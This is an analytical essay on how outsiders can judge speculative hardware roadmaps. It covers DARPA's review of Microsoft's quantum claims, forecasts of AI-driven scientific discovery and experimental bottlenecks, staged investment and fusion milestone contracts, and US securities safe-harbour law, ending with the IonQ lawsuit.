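DARPA moved Microsoft into the final phase of its pilot in February 2025, about two weeks before the *Nature* paper appeared. More than 50 experts from industry, government and science had analysed the plans of Microsoft and PsiQuantum, according to Defense News' *DARPA continues quest to validate quantum computing utility* (2025). When Legg's critique came out, Nayak defended Microsoft by telling Scientific American that DARPA had independently evaluated the company's results, including proprietary ones. In the same article, Sergey Frolov, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, said the *Nature* paper had no scientific value and probably needed to be retracted.

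DARPA's experts may have seen convincing data that Microsoft hasn't published. They may instead have treated the Majorana modes as a risk in the plan and asked whether the rest of it would produce a useful computer if the modes behaved as hoped. Or they may have made a mistake. Nayak's account of the review fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. He writes that DARPA first judged that Microsoft could plausibly build such a computer in a reasonable time, and then evaluated its architectural designs and engineering plan. Executive Gov (2025) similarly reports that the experts checked fault tolerance, research plans, components and applications, among other things. DARPA shares its findings within the US government, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

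An outsider can still use the result by splitting the estimate in two:

chance of a useful machine = chance that the effect is real × chance of building the machine if it is

Suppose an outsider gives Microsoft a 20% chance of having usable Majorana modes and, if it has them, a 10% chance of building a useful computer by 2033. The overall chance is 2%. A pass from 50 experts who spent two years on the engineering plan might reasonably raise the second estimate to 30%. That would triple the overall chance to 6%, with the estimate for the physics still at 20%.

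Whether a pass should raise the first number, the probability that the effect is real, depends on what the reviewers tested. If they would pass 90% of companies whose effect was real and 45% of those whose effect was not, a pass doubles the odds and raises the probability from 20% to 33%. If they would pass only 10% of the second group, it rises to 69%. If they assumed the effect was real and reviewed everything else, it stays at 20%. If we don't know which kind of review took place, a small increase makes sense. Raising the number to 69% would require some public sign that DARPA had tested for the effect itself.

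A pass also doesn't cover claims the company made later. Microsoft set its 2029 date about 16 months after DARPA advanced it, and DARPA is asking about 2033. DARPA (2023) described a planned machine that would fit in a closet and control more than a million qubits, whereas the published lifetime for Majorana 2 comes from a single wire. A pass doesn't answer a specific public criticism either, unless the reviewers say they looked into it. Nobody outside the review knows whether DARPA's team ran the protocol on the barrier settings that the *Nature* paper left out.

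The reviewers' independence may also weaken as the work goes on. In 2025 DARPA described the goal of the final phase as "validation and co-design" of a useful computer. Experts who help improve a design gain valuable knowledge of it, but they may find it harder to conclude that it is hopeless.

Public review has weaknesses of its own. Legg's critique took 15 months to appear, and in that time Microsoft announced a second chip and a shorter timeline. *Nature*'s referees asked a good question but did not find the coding errors. Outside critics also see only what a company releases, and Nayak has said that Microsoft cannot share some relevant information. But anyone can check how much of Legg's argument the data supports, whereas outsiders know only that Microsoft passed DARPA's review and have to guess why.

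### What reviewers of AI hardware could copy

Much of QBI would transfer easily to reviewing oscillators, thermodynamic chips and reversible logic. An AI chip should be easier to review than a topological qubit, because its main claim is usually about energy use, which a reviewer can check with a power meter.

| What QBI does | A version for AI hardware |
|---|---|
| Sets a pass mark in dollars and a year | Sets a maximum cost and electricity use per finished answer, at a stated quality and by a stated year |
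| Asks for a list of risks and the prototypes that would reduce them | Asks which chip will measure each unknown, such as how energy grows with the number of oscillators |
| Judges companies against criteria, not each other | Compares each machine with the best conventional model on a current GPU |
| May bar its testers from entering as competitors | Excludes reviewers who sell or invest in a rival chip |
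| Tests several generations of a machine against the roadmap | Repeats the measurements on each new chip and compares them with the company's earlier predictions |

DARPA also limits its programme managers' terms. Joe Altepeter, who had run QBI since it began, handed over to Stoutimore in 2026. A new manager has less reason to defend old decisions, although Stoutimore had been Altepeter's deputy from the start.

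A review programme for AI hardware should be less secretive than DARPA's. Some confidentiality is necessary, because companies won't show reviewers their designs if rivals can read them. DARPA doesn't expect to stop companies from publishing their own data, but that leaves the choice to each company. The AI programme could require a one-page public statement with each pass, listing which effects the reviewers saw measured, on how many devices, and which effects they assumed. This would reveal no manufacturing secrets. In Microsoft's case, outsiders would have learned whether DARPA's experts had seen evidence of Majorana modes or had assumed they existed. The programme should also announce which companies did not pass.

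No programme on QBI's scale appears to review roadmaps for AI hardware. The nearest equivalent is MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies run standard AI tasks on their machines under common rules and can also measure the whole system's power draw. Other entrants examine the results before publication. This covers much of what a buyer needs to know about a finished chip, but MLPerf only tests working machines, so Unconventional AI could not enter its oscillator computer until it had built one.

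## Whether AI systems will find the missing physics

Some AI plans have no design or machine for reviewers to test, and expect future AI systems to supply one. A plan might reasonably leave the mechanism to those systems if AI becomes a better researcher than any human and companies can run millions of copies of it. A company that hires good researchers doesn't have to name their discoveries in advance, and nobody in the mid-1990s could have been sure which material would replace silicon dioxide in transistors.

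Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluator METR, makes roughly this claim. Her forecast of molecular nanotechnology, quoted by Epoch AI, also covers "near-light-speed spacecraft". Its period of a year or two starts only once superhuman AI agents exist in vast numbers. She told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that by the early 2030s AI would probably outdo the best human experts at all work done from a computer. She thought the AIs could then use human labour to build robots. Within perhaps a couple of years, they might control enough machinery to run the factories that make their own chips, though she was very unsure how hard that would be.

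### Which steps have evidence

Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits, sets out three thresholds for AI in a given field. AI reaches adequacy when it could make some progress there without humans. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the humans would, and supremacy when removing the humans would speed the field up. Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. AI would then pass the same thresholds in the production of AI, from power plants to chip factories. She thinks this would mainly require companies to install AI in enough places and build enough robots, because by then AI would learn physical skills from far less data.

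Forethought describes a loop in which AI would take over the research and design work that people now do at companies such as NVIDIA, the manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML. The resulting chips would run more AI for the same energy, and the extra AI would design the next chips. Forethought estimates that better software and chips could together increase AI's effective computing power by about 18 orders of magnitude, with software accounting for 12 and ordinary chips for about two. Only the last four need a kind of chip that nobody knows how to make, so on this estimate AI could gain about 14 orders of magnitude without new physics. A roadmap for more operations per joule can't rely on software in this way.

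The history of chips gives the loop some support. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that research effort on chips had grown 18-fold since the early 1970s. Effort therefore doubled about four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. If AI could supply the effort, each generation of chips would provide more researchers than the next one needed, and the loop would accelerate. But the paper measured effort by research spending, which also pays for equipment and test wafers. The industry was also improving one basic device, the silicon transistor, throughout that period.

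There is good evidence that more research improves an existing technology. Epoch AI also thinks it plausible that AI would far surpass human experts once it automated AI research. Cotra's last step is an assumption that a great many excellent researchers would develop a particular new technology within a year or two. Whether it holds depends on how hard the technology is, which is why Epoch AI wants more design studies.

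### Results that a computer can check

AI's most impressive discoveries so far are in mathematics. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the first step in one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed this type of theory in 1954, and versions of it describe every known force except gravity. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, explains that physicists already got good answers from the theory using well-tested approximations and simulations, but lacked an exact definition of it and a proof that the definition made sense.

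OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, then examined whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues were comparing the theorem's definitions with the standard ones. By 25 November, they had found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills (Douglas and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

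This is a theorem about an existing physical theory. It gives physicists' calculations a firmer basis, but it doesn't identify a previously unobserved phenomenon that engineers could use. In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* (2026), the physicist Nathaniel Craig describes working with GPT-6 Astra on a candidate definition, on a grid of points, of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles. The same limitation applies to that work.

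Another October result is closer to computing. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, which means that a family of hard logic problems has faster algorithms than most computer scientists believed. A better algorithm can reduce the number of operations a task needs, but it doesn't change the energy each operation uses.

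Mathematics suits AI because a model can try thousands of arguments and a computer can reject the bad ones with little effort, without anyone building anything. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that people still need to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it. OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

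### Results that need a laboratory

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins with evidence of binding to five targets (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*). Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News (2026) summary of a news report in *Nature*.

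A success rate of 11% is very useful when tests are cheap and can run at the same time. If each design succeeds independently, 20 designs have a 90% chance of including at least one that binds. If the tests had to run one after another and each took six months, the first success would take about four and a half years on average. The proteins also bind through known chemistry, so they are evidence that AI can design things within a known mechanism.

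Materials science shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI has found anything new. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, chose recipes with the help of AI, mixed and heated powders, and analysed the products with X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The automated analysis had probably misidentified most of them, which were known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the AI had predicted.

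The best candidate for a new physical mechanism comes from optics. In *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) connected a group of AI agents called Qiushi Engine to a laser, a device with more than two million adjustable pixels, a diffuser that scrambles light, and cameras. They gave the agents only a broad theme, optical computing for AI. Over about 21 hours, the agents developed four ideas, including one they called optical bilinear interaction, which they then refined and tested.

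Suppose two inputs produce light waves a and b at the same point on a camera. The camera records the intensity of the combined wave:

|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2 Re(a\*b)

Here a and b are complex numbers that give each wave's strength and phase, a\* is the complex conjugate of a, and Re means the real part. The first two terms each depend on one input, but the last depends on both. Shifting the phase of one wave changes only the last term, so the agents took measurements at four phases and combined them to isolate the product a\*b. Attention, an operation in large language models, computes a similar product for each pair of tokens. The optical version passed a logic test with four tokens and then distinguished pairs of tokens by category in a test with eight.

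Yang and colleagues believe this is the first time an AI system has proposed an unreported physical mechanism and confirmed it by experiment. That is a real advance in what AI can do without help, but wave interference and the use of phase shifts to measure it are old physics. The agents combined them in a new way with a scattering material to compare tokens. The material's effect on the light is fixed, whereas attention depends on numbers that a model learns in training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism could lead to fast, energy-efficient hardware, but they measured neither speed nor energy. The mechanism belongs in the third grade of ignorance because the effect has been shown but there is no manufacturable design, and the size of any saving is unknown.

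An earlier kind of machine search came closer to finding an unexpected effect. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to reconfigure a reprogrammable chip until it could tell two tones apart. Some parts of the final circuit had no wired connection to its output, yet the circuit performed worse when he disabled them. It was apparently using a physical interaction that no designer had intended. The circuit also performed worse in a different area of the same chip, so a factory could not have relied on it.

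### How experiments limit the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects on the world will depend more on human and organisational change. Searching for an unknown effect is one of the open-ended tasks that are harder for AI, since someone must choose what to look for and then wait for experimental results.

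Physicists disagree about how long asking good questions will remain a human job. At a conference in Denver in March 2026, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said that asking good questions was the essence of physics and still entirely human. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard told the same audience that AI could provide 10,000 Einsteins a century. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that both thought AI might learn to ask good questions within a decade. Qiushi Engine has already made a modest start. But even very capable AI systems would still need observations to test their theories, just as physicists needed a solar eclipse to check Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight.

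Amdahl's law, which limits how much one better component can improve a machine, also limits the gain from faster thinking. If thinking takes 60% of a project's time and becomes instant, while the experiments keep their pace, the project runs 1/0.4, or 2.5, times faster. Adding more AI researchers can't improve on this unless they also change the experiments. If the experimental stage becomes e times faster and thinking used to take a fraction f of the time, the most the whole project can speed up is

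e / (1 − f)

| Speed of the experimental stage | Thinking was 30% of the time | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.4 times faster | 2.5 | 10 |
| 2.3 times faster | 3.3 | 5.8 | 23 |
| 4 times faster | 5.7 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 times faster | 14 | 25 | 100 |

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. If a project was 60% thinking and 40% experiments, a tenfold speedup would require experiments to run four times faster, even if the thinking took no time. Cotra's forecast may require a larger speedup. If human researchers would take 50 years to develop molecular nanotechnology, developing it in two years would be a 25-fold speedup, and the experiments in such a project would have to run ten times faster.

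The share of research time spent on thinking varies greatly between fields. Qiushi Engine tested a theory about the coherence of light in just under three hours, and Yang and colleagues estimate that similar work would take trained graduate researchers weeks to months. If it took them 160 working hours, the system was about 55 times faster, which is possible only if experiments would have taken up less than 2% of the researchers' time. Experiments in optics can be this quick because a computer can set up the next one by changing pixels. *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems* (2026) tested an AI on another optical system, based on a fibre that carries light in many patterns at once. The AI includes a critic agent that looks for counterexamples and states what would prove a hypothesis wrong.

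Chips are a much less favourable case. An advanced wafer spends about three months in the factory, so a team that needs the results of one batch before it can design the next gets about four rounds a year. A million AI researchers could improve the designs on each batch, but they wouldn't make it arrive sooner. Kyu found that a typical chipmaking breakthrough takes 12 to 15 years, which a 2.5-fold gain would cut to between five and six. If thinking accounts for only 30% of the work, a breakthrough would still take eight to eleven years.

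Some of the necessary knowledge is also not written down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that none succeeded from published descriptions alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had built one. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss this sort of tacit knowledge in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate about when AI could maintain and reproduce itself without people. Cotra thinks this could happen fairly soon, while Lee thinks it may never happen.

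### How AI could shorten the experiments

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that when she and others who expect fast progress look into a particular bottleneck, they find that it may lower the maximum speed but seldom justifies expecting growth to stay near its present rate. That is a fair reply to people who see many bottlenecks. She also wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that she expects physical bottlenecks to delay the AI industry's adoption of new AI by no more than a couple of years after the AI is capable enough. That estimate is about installing a technology that already works, which is easier to schedule than discovering one.

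The two camps also draw on different periods of history. People who expect slow change point out that rich economies have grown at about 2% a year for over a century, despite the arrival of electricity, television and computers. Those who expect fast change look back thousands of years and see growth accelerating as larger populations produced more ideas. Neither record shows how many experiments a new kind of chip will need.

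AI could reduce that number by choosing experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is good evidence that AI can handle some open-ended research. If the same gain applied to the time spent on experiments in physics, a project that was 60% thinking could run 5.8 times faster. But these experiments all ran on computers, and saving computing power doesn't necessarily mean needing fewer rounds in a factory.

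Simulation could replace some experiments. It can only reveal effects that follow from the equations it uses, but a new superconductor, for example, would probably obey the quantum mechanics that physicists already know. The computation needed for an exact answer generally grows exponentially with the number of interacting electrons, so physicists have to approximate. Approximate results can raise false hopes, as they did for the claimed superconductor LK-99. Better approximations, which AI may well discover, would therefore help hardware research more than another million researchers using the existing ones.

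Automated laboratories could help where human working hours set the pace. A robot that runs all 168 hours of the week works 4.2 times as long as a person who works 40, which is about the fourfold gain needed to fit a century into a decade in the 60% case. Chip factories already run day and night, so they would need faster processes or a way to learn from small test structures before the wafer is finished. Many AI-designed projects may also compete for the same factories and instruments, which could slow experiments unless somebody builds more.

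Davidson's formula can turn these gains into probabilities. At the ordinary pace, a field with 30 years of failure and a first-trial probability of 1/300 had about a 3% chance of success within ten years. If AI makes research 2.5 times faster for the whole decade, the ten years count as 25 and the chance rises to 7%. With a tenfold gain, it rises to 23%. If the faster research begins only halfway through the decade, the chances are 5% and 14% respectively. A company that expects AI to find its mechanism should therefore be able to explain when the AI will be good enough, how long each round of experiments takes and what would shorten it. These probabilities apply only if the effect exists, so a forecaster who thinks there is only an even chance of that should halve them.

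## How investors commit money before the science is known

Investors can be right to fund a project they expect to fail if the prize is large enough and they can find out early whether to stop. Suppose a machine would cost 100 to build and pay 1,000 if the physical effect behind it is real, and the chance of that is 5%. An investor who commits the full 100 at once gets back 50 on average, a loss of 50.

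Now suppose a test costing 10 can show for certain whether the effect is real. The investor always pays for the test, but builds the machine only in the 5% of cases where it will work, for a profit of 900. That is worth 45 on average, or 35 after paying for the test. The investor no longer pays for machines that can't work, though the effect is no more likely to be real than before.

Real tests make mistakes. If a test passes 90% of real effects and 10% of false ones, 14% of cases pass (4.5% real and 9.5% false). Building after every pass costs 14 on average and brings in 45, which leaves 21 after subtracting the 10 spent on the test. A pass raises the chance that the effect is real to only 32%, so the machine probably won't work, but the expected return still justifies building it.

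| How the investor commits | Average result at a 5% chance | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | −50 | 10% |
| After a perfect test | +35 | 1.1% |
| After a test that passes 90% of real effects and 10% of false ones | +21 | 2.4% |
| After a test that passes 90% of both | −55 | 11% |

A test that can't tell a real effect from a false one is worse than no test, because it costs money. Un-0's images were such a test of Unconventional AI's energy claim, because the simulation left energy out.

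Staging doesn't make every project worth funding. In the example, a real effect always leads to a machine that sells. If only half of real effects do, the average gain of 21 becomes an average loss of 1.5, and the investor needs another checkpoint between confirming the effect and building the factory.

Paying for the test makes sense at any chance above 2.4%, so an outsider who sees the payment can infer only that the investor's estimate was probably higher than that. The payment is even weaker evidence about the date. If a roadmap promises the machine in five years, an investor who expects it in twelve, or doubts it will ever work, could still sensibly pay for the first stage.

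### Unconventional AI's seed round

Unconventional AI raised its $475 million in December 2025, before it had a chip or had released even a simulated model. Rao told Bloomberg that this was the first phase of a plan that could reach $1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Unconventional AI Raises $475 Million Seed Round at $4.5 Billion Valuation*. Neither Rao nor his investors appear to have named a test that the second phase depends on, although the plan sounds like staged funding.

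The first phase is also a large share of the total. If the investor in the example had to spend 47.5 of the 100 before getting a perfect answer, the average gain would fall from 35 to almost zero. Long before it spends $475 million, Unconventional AI could learn whether its oscillators save energy, but an early answer helps its investors only if the company stops or changes its plan when the answer is bad.

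Unconventional AI's $4.5 billion valuation reflects both the chance of success and the size of the prize, and outsiders can't separate them. If investors think success would make the company worth $450 billion, a 1% chance justifies the price. If they think it would be worth $45 billion, they need a 10% chance. Both percentages ignore how long investors must wait for a return. An investor who wants 20% a year and expects to wait eight years would need chances of about 4.3% and 43% instead.

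Headline valuations of startups tend to be too high. Investors usually get preferred shares. If the company is sold cheaply, these entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Yet the headline figure is calculated as if every share were equally valuable. The finance researchers Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev estimated that the reported values of 135 American startups were on average 48% above fair value because of this and similar terms.

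An early investor can make money even if the milestone is never reached, by selling to a later investor at a higher price. Prices can move quickly. EconoTimes' *Etched, Unconventional AI and Legora Disclose $2.075 Billion in Funding* (2026) reports that Etched, which makes chips for running trained AI models, was valued at $10.3 billion on 23 July 2026 and $21 billion on 18 August.

Etched's investors had more evidence, though. The trading firm Jane Street, which led the August round, had received the company's first rack of hardware in July and said that it had tested the chip and was "pleased with the early results". Etched also had customer contracts worth more than $1 billion. Jane Street had an interest in praising a company it was investing in, and its statement gave no measurements. Still, a customer that has run its own work on a chip knows how well the chip handles that work, which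 nobody can yet know about an oscillator chip. The same October EconoTimes article lists no funding for Unconventional AI after the seed round.

### What a founder's record can tell investors

Rao's investors backed his record as much as his plan. He co-founded Nervana Systems, an AI chip company that Intel bought for roughly $400 million in 2016, and then MosaicML, which Databricks bought for about $1.3 billion in 2023. The Next Web credits this record with attracting the seed money. Andreessen Horowitz, which led the round with Lightspeed, introduces him by naming the same two companies in *The 80-Year Bet* (Rao and Bornstein, 2025), an interview it published on the day of the announcement.

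Rao's record at Nervana and MosaicML is good evidence that he can recruit engineers, raise money and build something a larger company wants. It is much weaker evidence that oscillators will work, because Nervana designed digital chips and MosaicML made software for training AI models, and neither depended on an effect that nobody had measured. Investors did well from the sale of Nervana to Intel, even though Intel stopped developing Nervana's chips in 2020 and they never became an established product.

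A founder's record should mainly raise an investor's estimate of the chance of building a business if the physics works. Suppose the investor gives the energy saving a 5% chance of being real and an ordinary team a 20% chance of turning it into a business, for an overall chance of 1%. If an experienced founder has a 40% chance instead, the overall chance is 2%, which could justify paying twice the price even though the estimate for the physics is still 5%.

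Rao also invested $10 million of his own money on the same terms as everyone else. That is a better signal than a founder's enthusiasm, because he loses the money if the company fails. But his investment was about 2% of the round and bought roughly 0.2% of the company. How much it reveals about his confidence depends on what share of his wealth it was.

Investors' reputations are informative if they have seen unpublished data or paid experts to check it. Sequoia, Lux Capital, DCVC and Jeff Bezos joined the two lead investors, for a total of six well-known backers. If each had investigated separately, and each approval doubled the odds that the effect was real, a 5% chance would rise to 77%. If the other five relied on one lead investor's work, the odds would double only once, and the chance would be under 10%. Investors in the same round often do rely on each other, and a company's list of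 backers doesn't show who checked what.

Theranos, a blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million and reached a valuation of about $9 billion with technology that did not work as its founder claimed. Several of its largest backers were rich families, not specialists in medical devices. The case shows that a high valuation and famous investors are little assurance that a technology works. Oscillator computing is not otherwise comparable, since Unconventional AI openly describes Un-0 as a simulation.

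### Fusion contracts that pay on results

A buyer or a government can avoid most of this guesswork by paying only after something works. The US Department of Energy does this in its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program, which supports private companies designing pilot fusion plants. *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*, published by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a participant in the programme, explains the terms. Each company agrees with the department in advance on milestones and a fixed price for each, and the department pays only after the company reaches the milestone. Companies must cover most of the cost, and Commonwealth is paying more than two-thirds in the current phase.

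The model came from NASA, which spent $788 million on a similar programme for private spacecraft that could carry cargo to the space station. The programme is best known for helping SpaceX, but in 2007 NASA ended its agreement with another company, Rocketplane Kistler, which had missed a milestone for raising private money. Rocketplane Kistler had earned about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and NASA gave most of the remaining money to another contractor.

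The fusion programme moved slowly at first. The Department of Energy chose eight companies in 2023, but reaching agreements with them took another year of negotiations, which Behr (2024) calls challenging in *White House forges deals with fusion pioneers*. The companies shared an initial $46 million, an average of less than $6 million each. In January 2025 the department announced that several had completed early scientific and technical milestones (Department of Energy, *New Awards from DOE Will Support Acceleration of Commercial Fusion Energy*, 2025). That June it opened the programme to new teams, partly because companies with other designs had entered the field since 2023.

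Officials have cited private investment as a sign of the Milestone fusion programme's success. American Nuclear Society's *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and* quotes a department official, Nehl, as saying that the original eight companies had raised over $350 million since the government put in its $46 million. That is more than seven private dollars for each public one. But investors were already putting large sums into fusion, so some of the $350 million would probably have come anyway. The total also measures investors' confidence, and a results-based programme is supposed to provide better evidence than that.

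The programme was still running in 2026, but its funding was less certain. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* sought money for later phases for the teams that had met their earlier requirements. In June 2026 the department published its final fusion roadmap, which keeps the programme, according to Orrick's *U.S. DOE Finalizes Roadmap to Accelerate Commercial Fusion* (2026). But Marshall (2026), in *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*, notes that the administration's budget for fiscal 2027 would cut fusion funding by roughly $40 million. A company that plans around milestone payments therefore depends on Congress for funding as well as on its own technical progress.

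Outsiders also need to know whether a milestone is technical, commercial or financial, because the programme includes all three. POWER's *DOE Milestone Program* lists among recent results the department's approval of a "preconceptual" power plant design by Xcimer Energy, a laser fusion company. That is useful progress, but a committee can approve a design on paper before anyone has shown that the plasma will behave as the design requires. A milestone payment for raising money is even weaker evidence about the physics.

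Microsoft's agreement with Helion is stricter because it requires Helion to deliver electricity. In May 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy power from Helion's first plant, which is due to start in 2028 and reach at least 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up. The energy company Constellation is to manage the sale. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, said Helion would face financial penalties if it failed to deliver, but the companies have not published the size of the penalties or the price of the power.

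Helion began work on the plant's site in Washington state in July 2025 and was still aiming for 2028 when it raised money in June 2026. In 2021 it had expected its prototype, Polaris, to demonstrate electricity production in 2024, but the machine only started operating at the end of that year and missed the date.

Microsoft's agreement with Helion commits Microsoft to very little, although people often treat it as a sign that the company expects fusion power in 2028. Microsoft pays only for electricity that Helion delivers, and the 50 megawatts in the contract is half of what the 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips would need. Helion risks more because it would owe penalties if it failed to deliver, so the contract is better evidence of Helion's confidence than of Microsoft's. How strong that evidence is depends on the size of the penalties, which is unpublished. Even running without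 a break and selling at a generous $100 per megawatt-hour, a 50-megawatt plant would earn only about $44 million a year, or 0.3% of Helion's $15.5 billion valuation.

| Commitment | When the money moves | Who loses most if the effect never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Unconventional AI's seed round | Before any chip exists | The investors |
| The fusion milestone programme | After each agreed milestone | The company and its private investors |
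| Microsoft and Helion | When the plant delivers power | Helion's investors, and Microsoft if it has no other supply |

Under the arrangements in the last two rows of the table, somebody still has to pay for the research before the result is known. Contracts that pay on results protect the buyer by moving the risk to private investors, who are then in the same position as investors in Unconventional AI. DARPA's staged awards to quantum computing companies move less of the risk to private investors, because DARPA pays for much of the testing.

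A similar contract would suit AI hardware well. Fusion negotiators had to agree on dozens of steps towards a power plant. A buyer of oscillator chips could instead offer a fixed price for the first chip to produce an image of a stated quality using less than a stated amount of electricity, measured at the plug. Neither side would need to know in advance how the chip would do this.

### What companies must disclose

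Most investors can't negotiate a test, so they depend on what companies choose or are obliged to tell them. US law makes it fairly safe for a public company to publish an optimistic roadmap. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, part of a 1995 reform of shareholder lawsuits, a forward-looking statement includes management's plans for future products and the assumptions behind them. Shareholders who sue over such a statement lose if any one of three things is true:

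- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ.
- The statement was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to matter to investors.
- The shareholders can't prove that the person who made or approved it actually knew it was false or misleading.

Lawyers call this a safe harbour. Because any one of the three is enough, most courts have held that good warnings protect a company whatever its executives believed. Critics think a warning can't be meaningful if the person giving it knows the forecast is false. The provision also doesn't require a company to update its forecasts, so an old roadmap can stay on the company's website after its engineers have given up on it.

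The protection has limits that matter for new hardware. It covers private lawsuits, but not actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It applies only to companies that already file public reports, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO). Rose observes in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* that companies going public through an ordinary IPO therefore don't share their projections.

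Around 2021 many young technology firms went public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell that has already raised money on the stock market. They published projections freely because they believed the safe harbour covered mergers. In 2024 the SEC removed that protection for SPAC mergers and tightened its guidance on projections in general. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that a company which bases projections on past results must now show those results at least as prominently. Under the guidance, companies should also clearly distinguish projections that have no operating history behind them, somewhat as the old chip roadmaps did with red cells.

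Courts have disagreed about how specific a warning has to be. In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), an appeals court protected statements that mixed forecasts with historical facts, as long as adequate warnings came with them (FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements*). In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), another court ruled that a judge could not dismiss the case before shareholders had seen internal documents, unless the company's warning had named the risk that materialised. Some lawyers feared this ruling would make the safe harbour useless, but Paul, Weiss, a law firm that has defended companies in such cases, later concluded that it had not.

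One result is long lists of generic risks. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, complained that "risk factors are disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). He suggested moving the risks that all companies share, such as natural disasters, into a general repository. That would help readers of hardware roadmaps if it made specific risks easier to find. An investor in an oscillator company learns more from a sentence stating that nobody has measured the energy use of an oscillator chip than from a warning about earthquakes.

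### The case against IonQ

The best-documented case of a roadmap for a new kind of computer is IonQ's. IonQ is one of the companies in the last stage of DARPA's quantum programme. In October 2020 it announced a 32-qubit computer, and the following March it agreed to merge with a SPAC. In its presentation for the merger, IonQ told investors it expected the machine to have a "quantum volume" of 4,194,304, or 2^22. Quantum volume is a measure of power that doubles with each additional usable qubit, so IonQ expected 22 of the 32 qubits to be usable. An announcement video described the machine as the world's most powerful quantum computer.

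In May 2022 Scorpion Capital, which had bet that IonQ's shares would fall, published a 183-page report attacking the company. It quoted anonymous former employees who said the company's 32-qubit machine did not exist. The shares fell from $7.86 to $4.34 in nine days, and shareholders sued.

In *Leacock v. IonQ, Inc.* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland dismissed a lawsuit by IonQ shareholders. Most of the claims about technology failed because the shareholders had not shown that IonQ's executives intended to mislead. The company's warnings counted heavily in its favour. Before the merger vote, IonQ had told shareholders that customers could not yet use the 32-qubit system and might never be able to. It had also described the system's quantum volume as an expected figure, not a measured one.

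IonQ's slides showed its computers shrinking to a black box by 2023, but in the small print the company described that picture as an illustration and "Not a designed system". In another note, it explained that a chip pictured for 2023 was an MIT project, not its own. IonQ had therefore disclosed that these milestones had no design behind them, and anyone who read the notes could have judged the roadmap accordingly. The judge's reasoning protects companies that disclose the truth in footnotes, so investors have good reason to read those first.

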